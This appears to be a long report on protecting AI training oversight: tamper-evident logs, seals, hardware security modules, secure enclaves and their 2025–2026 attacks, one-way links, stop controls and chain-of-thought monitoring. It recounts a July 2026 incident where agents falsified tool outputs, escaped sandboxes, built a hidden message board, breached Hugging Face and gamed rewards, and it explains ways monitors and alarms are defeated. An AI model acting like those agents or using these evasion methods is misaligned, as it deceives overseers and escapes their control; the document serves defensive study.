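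The first is a transcript inside the agent's sandbox. It is easy to set up and can be detailed, but the agent may be able to edit the file or interfere with the program that writes it. Adding a hash chain wouldn't help much, because the agent could falsify an entry before the program hashed it.

The second is the tool server, a program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's commands and passes them on. It can record exactly which command it received and what came back. If the agent can't get into the server, it can't change that record. But the output comes from inside the sandbox, where the agent may have replaced the test program with one that always prints "all tests passed". The log is good evidence that the sandbox returned that message, but not that the tests passed. Someone has to run the tests on a clean copy to establish that.

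The third is the network gateway, which handles all traffic in and out of the sandbox. It can record which computers the agent connected to, when, and how much data it transferred. It can't record what happens inside the sandbox, and it may not be able to read encrypted traffic. But it will record a download that the agent left out of its transcript.

| Record | Can show | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
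| Transcript in the sandbox | Detailed activity inside the sandbox | Anything the agent removes or falsifies |
| Tool server's log | Commands received and output returned | What a program did between the two |
| Network gateway's log | Connections, times and amounts of data | Activity that stays inside the sandbox |

A developer should probably keep all three and compare them. If the transcript shows only a local test but the gateway recorded a 50-megabyte download in the same minute, a reviewer should find out what the agent downloaded. The comparison is most useful when the records don't share a weakness, such as an administrator account that can edit more than one of them.

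*The agents used better integrity primitives*, an essay on the July incident, recommends that the program that executes an agent's commands sign each record with a key the agent never holds. It also recommends chaining and timestamping the records, and storing them so that resetting a sandbox can't delete its history. This is sensible advice, but the signatures are only reliable if the signing program is protected from the agent. An agent that gained control of that program could get valid signatures on false records without seeing the key.

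Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest strengthening the boundary with attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. An outsider could then check that an unmodified recorder was handling the agent's commands. They haven't built this yet, and an agent could still act through a route the recorder doesn't cover.

### What happened to the records in July 2026

During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents tried to falsify their transcripts as they worked and to edit logs afterwards. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than automatic graders.

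METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research organisation Redwood Research, covers about 1,300 transcripts. At least 96 of them, just over 7%, contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for more extensive falsification and found none, but acknowledge that they might have missed more sophisticated falsification. They also saw no successful edits to the original transcripts after the fact, but couldn't rule them out.

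The two accounts may still be compatible. OpenAI could mean that nobody altered the stored logs, which is consistent with what the investigators saw. An unaltered log can still contain false outputs if they were already false when the recorder received them. OpenAI's monitors may also have used a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, but METR reports that OpenAI's version of the evaluation never ran such a check. A false output in a transcript therefore couldn't have fooled the scorer. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show whether one could have fooled the monitors. *The agents used better integrity primitives* describes OpenAI's statement as proved false, but the investigators didn't conclude that, and checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their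 work.

Better logs would have made some of the investigation easier. The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. If OpenAI had sent the roots to an outside party during the evaluation, the investigators could have checked that nobody had changed or removed any entries since. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them and test their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because of resets. A recorder outside the sandbox might have preserved that activity.

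The copy of the message board that agents had used to communicate had a similar problem. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to a system that hosted the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. A hash of the board from July 13, stored where the agents couldn't reach it, would have shown whether any messages posted by then had later changed. It would not have helped with the falsified tool outputs. To check those, the investigators would have needed a separate record of the commands that actually ran.

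## Seals, secure chips and one-way links

Even a well-designed log depends on physical equipment. A technician who opens a server may be able to copy its signing key or swap the disk that stores the roots. Utilities seal meter housings to deal with this kind of risk. A data centre can also seal its servers, protect keys with secure chips, and use links that carry data in only one direction.

### Seals and the people who check them

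A seal is tamper-evident, so it should show an inspector whether someone has opened a rack door, a server's case or a network switch. It is useful against people, such as contractors or the developer's own staff, who can reach the equipment and want to hide what they did.

*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection. Cutting a seal off doesn't defeat it, because the inspector will see that it is missing. Every seal therefore needs a unique number, and someone has to keep a list of which number belongs where. For top-secret systems, *Tamper Evident Seals* (GCSB, 2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, requires agencies to keep a secured register of every seal they buy and the asset it protects. Agencies should compare the seals with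 the register at least once a year, and contractors should not buy seals for the government independently.

Checking seals once a year would be too infrequent for AI training, because a run could begin and end between two inspections. A developer that relies on seals should check them before and after each important run.

Roger Johnston led teams at two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne, that tested how well seals work. In an early study, Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 seals they examined. The later results cover 244 kinds, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. Over half were in use for critical applications, and 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each, by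 one practised person with low-tech tools:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

These times leave out practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack. The team developed 393 attacks and proved that 7% would fool a real inspector, using blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. For 34%, it had no users to test against and relied on its own judgement. But in a separate test of tamper-evident packaging, 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at spotting a student's low-tech tampering.

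Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. The correlation between price and defeat time was 0.10, so price explained about 1% of the variation ($0.10^2 = 0.01$). On average, seals took 0.3 seconds longer to defeat for each extra dollar they cost.

Training seems to be a better investment. According to Johnston, 60% of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, which more often change how people install and inspect the seal than the seal itself. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks, see samples of attacked seals and practise.

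Johnston also thinks that conventional seals have a basic design flaw. They have to preserve the evidence of tampering until someone inspects them, which gives the intruder time to hide it or fit a fresh counterfeit. His alternative is the *anti-evidence seal*, which holds secret information from installation and erases it when someone opens the seal. The intruder then has no evidence to hide and would have to recreate the erased secret. Johnston and Warner list some drawbacks, including battery life, false alarms and extra work for users.

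### Hardware security modules

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a small, separate computer that creates and uses cryptographic keys but never releases them in readable form. A program sends it data and gets back a signature.

If a hardware security module (HSM) holds the key that signs a log's roots, an intruder who takes over the logging server can ask it to sign false roots but can't copy the key. After removing the intruder, the developer can trust new signatures again. If the key were stored in an ordinary file, the developer would have to assume that the intruder had kept a copy.

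The hardware security module (HSM) relies on sensors that trigger the erasure of its keys if someone attacks it with tools. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes a module that banks used to check customers' PINs. It was a safe containing a small computer, and opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. This was meant to keep the keys from the bank's own programmers.

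FIPS 140-3, a standard that NIST publishes for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. Their physical requirements are roughly as follows:

| Level | Physical requirement | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-grade components | Nothing specific to tampering |
| 2 | Coatings, seals or locks that show signs of an attack | Tamper-evident |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover | Tamper-responding at the covers |
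| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Tamper-responding on all sides |

Level 2 can depend on seals, so Johnston's findings apply to it. The higher levels depend less on an inspector but can produce false alarms. Anderson and Kuhn mention a family of smartcards whose sensor for abnormal clock signals went off so often that the cards' operating system stopped using it. In a training run, a false alarm that erased the scorer's key would stop scoring until someone set up a new key.

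An HSM can also keep a log of its own use. Entrust's *Audit Logging* describes how this works in the company's nShield modules:

1. The HSM creates a signing key for its log and keeps the private half inside.
2. It writes an entry for each administrative operation and, if the owner chooses, for each use of a key. Every entry has a sequence number.
3. After at most ten entries, it signs a block containing their hashes.
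4. A server outside the HSM passes the entries and the signed blocks to the owner's log storage.

If the server loses or deletes entries, a gap in the numbers will reveal it, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. The HSM also sends periodic "heartbeat" messages, so a long silence is suspicious. If someone resets the HSM's clock, the HSM logs the earlier time. This feature would have helped with the tachographs whose clocks corrupt mechanics could change.

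The HSM's log doesn't show which program requested an operation, because the HSM doesn't receive that information. An investigator could learn that a key signed something at 3:02, but not whether the request came from the real scorer or from an agent using the scorer's account. To tell these apart, the developer needs a separate record of which programs connected to the HSM.

### Attestation

An HSM protects a key but doesn't verify that the right program is using it. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) protects a whole program while it runs. The processor encrypts the program's memory and is supposed to keep out everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for entire virtual machines, and Nvidia offers a version for graphics processors. A TEE can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the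 customer wanted (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

Attestation begins with a *measured start-up*. Before each piece of software runs, the hardware or the previous piece of software computes its hash and adds it to a running total. In a typical design,

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \parallel H(c_i)\big)$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of software and $m_i$ is the measurement so far. As in a hash chain for a log, a change to any piece changes the final measurement $m$. The processor then signs a report containing $m$ with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. A *verifier*, which is a program on another machine, checks the report and decides whether to trust the sender.

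A developer could use this to make the trainer accept scores only from approved scorer code:

1. Reviewers examine the scorer, and the developer puts its measurement, $m^*$, on a list of approved versions.
2. The scorer starts in a TEE and creates a key pair there. The private half stays in the encrypted memory.
3. The verifier sends the scorer a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing the number, the measurement $m$ and the scorer's public key.
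4. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and whether $m = m^*$. If everything matches, it tells the trainer to accept this public key, and it releases the key that decrypts the held-out answers.
5. For each episode, the scorer evaluates the submission and signs the episode's number $j$, the submission's hash and the score $r$:

$$\sigma_j = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(j,\; H(x_j),\; r_j\big)$$

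6. The trainer checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches the submission it expected, and refuses a second score for the same episode.

Here $x_j$ is the submission and $sk$ is the scorer's private key. If an engineer changes one line of the scorer, the scorer's measurement no longer matches, so the modified version never receives the answers and the trainer rejects its scores. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report, and the episode number and hash stop anyone from attaching a good score to the wrong work.

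This design can fail without any attack on the hardware. The measurement describes the software at start-up, so it stays the same if a submission later exploits a bug in the scorer. The submitted code should therefore run in a separate virtual machine that has no access to the signing key. An engineer who can edit the list of approved versions can also add a modified scorer to it. And an approved scorer will put a valid signature on a score computed from false inputs.

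### An old warning about secure chips

Anderson and Kuhn called their 1996 paper a cautionary note because companies were relying on claims of tamper resistance that nobody had tested independently. Their main example was a Dallas Semiconductor security chip that a European signals agency had described as the most secure processor on general sale. Kuhn took less than three months to extract the secrets from systems that used the chip. He worked in a student laboratory with an ordinary computer and about $300 of equipment.

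"Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note" says the critical question is "whether an opponent can obtain unsupervised access to the device". A service engineer could defeat the banks' PIN module by disabling its sensors on one visit and taking the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules under observation and closely controlled service visits. Commercial protection was inadequate against a well-funded opponent with unsupervised access. A senior agency official who read a draft of the paper said that one can at most impose cost and delay.

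Anderson and Kuhn mentioned a laboratory technique for observing a chip through its back. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is now building protection for the back into the silicon. But a shield on a chip doesn't protect the connection between the processor and its memory, where the recent physical attacks took place.

### Attacks on secure processors in 2025 and 2026

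Like the Dallas chip, modern TEEs keep their programs in encrypted memory outside the processor. Server versions have to encrypt far more memory than the earlier versions for personal computers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up some guarantees when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Encrypting the same data at the same address now gives the same result each time, which leaks information. The processor also can't check whether the encrypted data it reads back is the latest version.

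Three groups exploited these weaknesses with an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one for under €50 and used it in an attack called Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attack, whose parts cost $159, not counting labour or research.

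Other attacks use only software. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Mior* (2026) each describe one against AMD's SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Read protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
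| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted Intel attestation keys; extracted signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the host's software | Forged attestation on Intel TDX |
| Fabricked | None | Software only | Read and changed protected memory; forged AMD attestation |
| Mior | None | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines | Read and changed protected memory; forged AMD attestation |
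| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | None | Software only | Extracted the root secret for attestation keys |

The physical part of these attacks can be quick. TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to the account Schneier quotes. DDRop needs one visit to install the interposer, and the rest happens in software. A seal on the server case might reveal the visit, but the median seal in Johnston's tests would have added only 43 seconds to the attack.

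Forged attestation is particularly serious for the scorer described above, because a modified scorer could present the approved measurement, receive the held-out answers and have the trainer accept its scores. Chuang and colleagues attacked Nvidia's system in a similar way, passing off another computer's attestation as their own and running the work without any protection. A developer that runs a reward model on graphics processors would have the same weakness.

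The manufacturers don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise still excludes such attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update cannot fix the encryption in current processors. AMD also excludes some software techniques. In its *TDXRay*, AMD puts known *side-channel* attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as patterns of memory use, outside its threat model.

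These exclusions are reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears other customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that tightly guarded data centres are more resistant, because someone has to install the interposer on the machine itself. The exclusions are a bigger problem when the interested party owns the machine. A developer that wants a flattering evaluation can open its own servers, so an outside evaluator shouldn't put much weight on their attestations. The evaluator would do better to run the scorer on its own hardware or in a data centre that neither side controls. Chuang and colleagues describe a related solution, in which users accept attestations only from specific processors they know are in secure places.

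### One-way links

A *data diode* is a network link that can carry data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other, so the receiving end cannot send anything back. A firewall can enforce the same rule in software, but an intruder with the right account can change its settings, whereas reversing a diode requires new hardware.

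In AI training, the diode's sending end would be in the training cluster and its receiving end at a separate log store. The recorder could send each entry out as soon as it was made. An agent that later took over the whole cluster couldn't log in to the store through the diode, because logging in requires a reply. It also couldn't read the store to learn what reviewers had noticed. Someone who broke into the store couldn't use the diode to get into the cluster either.

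A one-way link protects the entries that have already crossed it, even from deletion. The receiving program must only add entries, and should treat everything that arrives as data rather than as commands. Otherwise an agent could send an entry containing a command to erase something from the store.

The lack of replies has a price. Most internet connections use acknowledgements, so the sender can resend whatever got lost. A diode can't carry them, and the sender never learns whether an entry arrived. The usual remedy is to send everything more than once. If each packet has an independent probability $p$ of getting lost and the sender transmits every packet $k$ times, the expected number of packets lost for good out of $N$ is

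$$N p^k$$

If a link loses one packet in a thousand, sending ten million packets once each loses about 10,000 of them. Sending each packet twice loses about 10, and sending each three times loses about 0.01 on average. These figures assume that losses are independent, but real losses often come in bursts, so the sender should space out the copies. The receiver can use sequence numbers to tell which packets are still missing. Entrust's HSM logs already include sequence numbers and travel by UDP, a protocol that doesn't wait for acknowledgements, so they should be able to cross a diode with little change.

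An engineer in the cluster also can't make remote repairs through the diode, such as restarting the receiving program or correcting its settings after checking them. If the store's disk fills up, the cluster keeps sending entries that the store can't save. The developer therefore needs staff at the receiving end, and should keep recent entries in the cluster until those staff confirm by another route that the entries have arrived. A reviewer who sees something alarming in the store can't send a stop command back through the diode, so that command needs its own path.

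Diodes are most likely to fail because of what people connect around them. An engineer who finds the arrangement inconvenient might add an ordinary cable for maintenance, or let one administrator's account manage both sides over another network. An agent could also flood the link with worthless entries, so the sender should limit how much each sandbox can log. Or it could write an entry that exploits a bug in the program that reads them, so that program should be simple.

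### Hands on the meter

A householder can tamper with an electricity meter by hand, and a seal makes that harder to hide. But a learning system acts through software. If an agent edits a scorer over the network, the seal on the server's case stays intact and the HSM's lid switch doesn't trip. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident reached outside systems through a supporting service, and no physical barrier around the servers would have stopped them.

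Seals and tamper sensors mostly guard against people, such as a technician with a grudge, an engineer hiding a mistake, or a company inflating its own results. The most useful physical protections against a learning system limit what software can do. A data diode has no return path, so even a very capable agent can't switch one on. A hardware security module (HSM) can hold a key that no program on the server can read, even if an agent controls the server.

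TEEs are less reliable in this role. They are meant to protect a program from the machine's own operating system, but the three software-only attacks defeated AMD's version of that protection. An agent that broke out of its virtual machine and took control of the host could try something similar. OpenAI's testing agents have already escaped from hardened virtual machines, which is the first step. Developers should probably keep the most important signing keys in a separate HSM, which runs much less software than a server and so gives an agent less to attack, although it could also have bugs.

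A learning system might also get physical help from people. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors among those who could install an interposer. An agent with access to the maintenance system could also get an honest technician to install one, by filing a plausible request to replace a memory module with a part from a particular supplier. Staff who work on scoring or logging hardware should confirm each request with a named colleague, through a channel that no agent can write to, and a second person should watch the work.

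## Alarms, stop controls and keeping monitoring apart from reward

A perfect record of an agent's misbehaviour stops nothing until somebody acts on it. For the oversight channel to work, a monitor has to pick up a signal and raise an alert, the alert has to reach a person, that person has to decide what to do, and a control has to stop the run. The time for all of this has to be shorter than the time the agent needs to do serious harm:

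$$t_{\text{signal}} + t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

A delay at any one step can make the others useless. An interested party can also attack whichever step is weakest.

### Treating silence as an alarm

In a simple burglar alarm, opening a door completes a circuit and rings a bell. A burglar who cuts the wire first can then open the door in silence. A *supervised line* prevents this by carrying a small current all the time. With a 12-volt supply and a 2,000-ohm resistor at the far end, the current is

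$$I = \frac{V}{R} = \frac{12}{2000} = 6\ \text{milliamps}$$

If someone cuts a wire to an alarm sensor, the current falls to zero, and if someone joins the two wires together, it jumps. The control panel treats either change as an alarm. A skilled burglar can still connect a matching resistor and disconnect the real sensor. In high-security systems, the panel therefore sends the sensor a fresh random number, and the sensor has to return an answer computed with a secret key.

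The equivalent for AI is a run that halts when its monitor stops reporting. A developer could give each run a permission that expires after 30 seconds, and have a program outside the sandbox renew it only while signed reports arrive from the monitor. If the monitor crashes or an agent cuts its connection, the permission expires and the run halts without having to receive a stop command.

Lengthening the time limit reduces needless halts but gives the agent more time unwatched. Suppose the monitor reports every 10 seconds, which is 8,640 times a day, and the network loses 1% of reports at random. A run that halted after one missing report would halt needlessly about 86 times a day. If it halted only after three in a row, this would happen about once in four months ($8{,}640 \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.009$ times a day), and the agent would get at most about 30 seconds unwatched. Real losses come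 in bursts, so the developer would have to measure them before choosing the limit.

The report must also show that the monitor is working. A monitor that receives an empty log can keep reporting no problems. Each report should therefore include the number of log entries the monitor has read, for comparison with the number the tool server recorded. The developer can also plant a known violation occasionally and halt the run if the monitor misses it.

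OpenAI has built a similar central system, called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research workload that runs a model and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system goes down, the models' output stops too.

### Making an alarm seem unreliable

A burglar can also defeat an alarm without touching the wiring, by setting it off every night until the guards assume every alarm is false and stop coming.

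AI monitors are vulnerable to floods of false alerts because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 episodes a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 100. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, about 8%, are real. If a faulty task or a deliberate agent then sets off 1,000 more false alerts, the share of real ones falls below 1%, and a tired engineer may start closing alerts without reading them.

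One remedy is to add checks between the monitor and the person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before the human response. The first consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. A model then reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and another automated investigation follows. Presumably the layers that need little computing check everything, and the more demanding ones check only what looks suspicious. The monitoring OpenAI introduced after the July incident adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

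Filters can also discard real alerts, so developers need rules about what staff may ignore. Nobody should be able to mute a type of alert without giving a reason and an expiry date. A sudden flood of false alerts should itself count as an incident. If alerts arrive faster than staff can review them, the affected runs should pause until staff catch up.

### The alerts of June and July 2026

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The later warnings, from OpenAI's technical report, were these:

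| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents brought down the service that supplied their software packages, and an alert followed | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
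| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

On 27 June, the monitoring signal triggered an alert, and people responded to it. They even found the message board, but the process failed when it came to deciding what to do. OpenAI doesn't explain the reasoning behind the decision. One possibility is that the evaluation asked agents to attack software, so activity that looked like an attack seemed normal and the alert was easy to dismiss.

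The July outage drew a stronger response, but staff treated it as a compromised service that needed repair. The leaders of the response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The day after evaluations resumed, agents got back onto the internet and built a new board. Within a few hours of its first message, more than 50 agents had found it, according to METR. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood even the July break-in mainly as a security issue. A security team that checks only whether the hole is closed may restart a run without asking why the agents were looking for holes. Alarm panels often stay in the alarm state until an authorised person resets them. Restarting a halted run should similarly need approval from someone who knows what the agents were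 trying to do.

By 19 July, the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for six days. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents were still active. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials, but an intruder who used them might have been able to silence the alarm.

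Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still handling light traffic. A stop control needs a complete list of what is running, and providing that list is Control Room's other purpose.

### The new stop rules

OpenAI has since set time limits for alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions:

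1. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. This is a goal rather than a guarantee.
2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
3. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is working on automatic termination of evaluations when nobody answers a page within a short time.

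The third rule reverses the burden of proof, so staff are expected to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, they let a run continue although the alert was real. The new rule would have covered that alert only if it counted as severe, and OpenAI is still developing the framework for deciding which alerts do.

If both limits are used in full and the stop takes 35 seconds, a run should end about an hour after detection. On 19 July, that would have been shortly after 13:00, well before agents read the secrets at 14:43. An hour may be too long in future, though. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent obtained secret data three minutes after uploading a malicious file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual aim.

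Automatic shutdown also has drawbacks. A false alarm can waste expensive computing time, and anyone who learns what triggers a shutdown can disrupt a project. These drawbacks seem minor for a single evaluation, because the developer can usually run it again. For a long training run, the default should be a pause that preserves the run's state, because it wastes less computing time than termination.

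### How much a hindsight estimate is worth

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. One described its plan as "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. OpenAI already had monitors but wasn't running them on these evaluations, so much of the failure was a lack of coverage. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

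Still, the estimate deserves less weight than a test on new cases would. When OpenAI reviewed its past runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour. If the deployed version includes those improvements, it was improved using the same case the estimate is about. METR didn't test the claim, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the estimate. That rate matters because a monitor that flagged every cybersecurity evaluation would also have caught this one.

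Paging staff is also only the second step in the chain. Staff received a real alert two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. An extra day's warning would have helped only if someone had used it to stop the agents.

A fairer test would freeze the monitor, run it on incidents its designers had never seen, and report how many it caught, how quickly it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised. OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to evade the monitors. Results on new attacks should count for more than the July replay.

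### Why penalising bad reasoning can backfire

Developers might lower a model's reward when a monitor catches it planning to cheat. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with an agent that had to complete partly written software so that all its tests passed. During training, the agent discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. A second model, which read the agent's reasoning and actions, was very good at spotting these cheats.

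The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. This stopped some of the cheating, but the agent also learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect it.

Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and the monitor subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from any attempt it flags. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and cheating always passes. If the monitor catches hidden cheating with probability $d$ and never flags honest work, honesty pays better than hidden cheating only when

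$$\lambda d > 1 - p$$

With invented values of $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the average rewards are:

| Strategy | Chance of being flagged | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheating, with the plan written out | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheating, with the plan left out | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The penalty gives the model its only reason to hide its plan, and makes hiding the best strategy by far. A penalty of 8 would make honest work the best choice again, but only until training produced a form of cheating that the monitor caught less often.

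Discarding flagged episodes is gentler but has a similar effect. Suppose there are 900 episodes of open cheating and 100 of hidden cheating, and monitoring flags 95% of the open cases and 10% of the hidden ones. After the developer removes the flagged episodes, 45 open and 90 hidden cases remain. Hidden cheating has risen from 10% of the cheating to 67%, and the model now trains on that mixture.

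Meters don't have this problem, because inspecting a meter doesn't directly change how the customer thinks. The closest equivalent would be an inspector who told a dishonest shopkeeper after every visit which clue had revealed the fraud.

### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep their models' reasoning out of the reward, and both have failed at times. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models that scored its training episodes had been able to read the reasoning of the models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scorer handled 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found the problem by running a new automated detection system on past training. The system is now meant to catch new cases.

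OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little damage, and Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

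The rest of the concern is about effects too small to measure. OpenAI found that scorers with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two scorers without access whose instructions differed slightly. If those two disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out an effect on 1% of scores. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower score each time. That would be

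$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Frontier training is so large that even this tiny share might teach the model to stop mentioning it, while the standard measure stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the exposure made the models suppress something of this kind at about 3%. It adds that a reader who assumed OpenAI had picked its evidence selectively would not find the case convincing.

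Anthropic's exposure was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6's training affected under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. The same article, written before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept monitoring apart from reward.

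Simple checks would find the larger errors. If a share $q$ of episodes is affected, and someone reads exactly what the scorer received in 100 random episodes, the chance of seeing at least one case is $1-(1-q)^{100}$:

| Exposure | Share of episodes | Chance of finding it in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, separate error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

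For rarer errors, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that can run on a large scale. The test changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes by more than its usual random variation. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

A stronger protection is a module that removes the reasoning before the output reaches the scorer, much like the protective interface on a meter. The developer would still need the test, because a new type of task might send its data to the scorer by a route that bypasses the module. The module also can't remove the reasoning that models sometimes put in the final answer, because the scorer has to read that answer.

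### The case for using the evidence

Keeping monitoring out of the reward helps keep a model's reasoning readable, but if a monitor detects cheating and the reward doesn't change, training makes the cheating more common. OpenAI's investigation contains many such cases. In one, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but its tools had no way to set one. It took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. This sort of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident.

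Developers have several ways to act on the evidence without rewarding a model for hiding its thoughts.

Engineers can use a monitor's alert to find the flaw in a task and fix it. The fix applies to every later attempt, whether or not the agent writes about the flaw. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. These repairs take work, and new flaws keep appearing in complex tasks.

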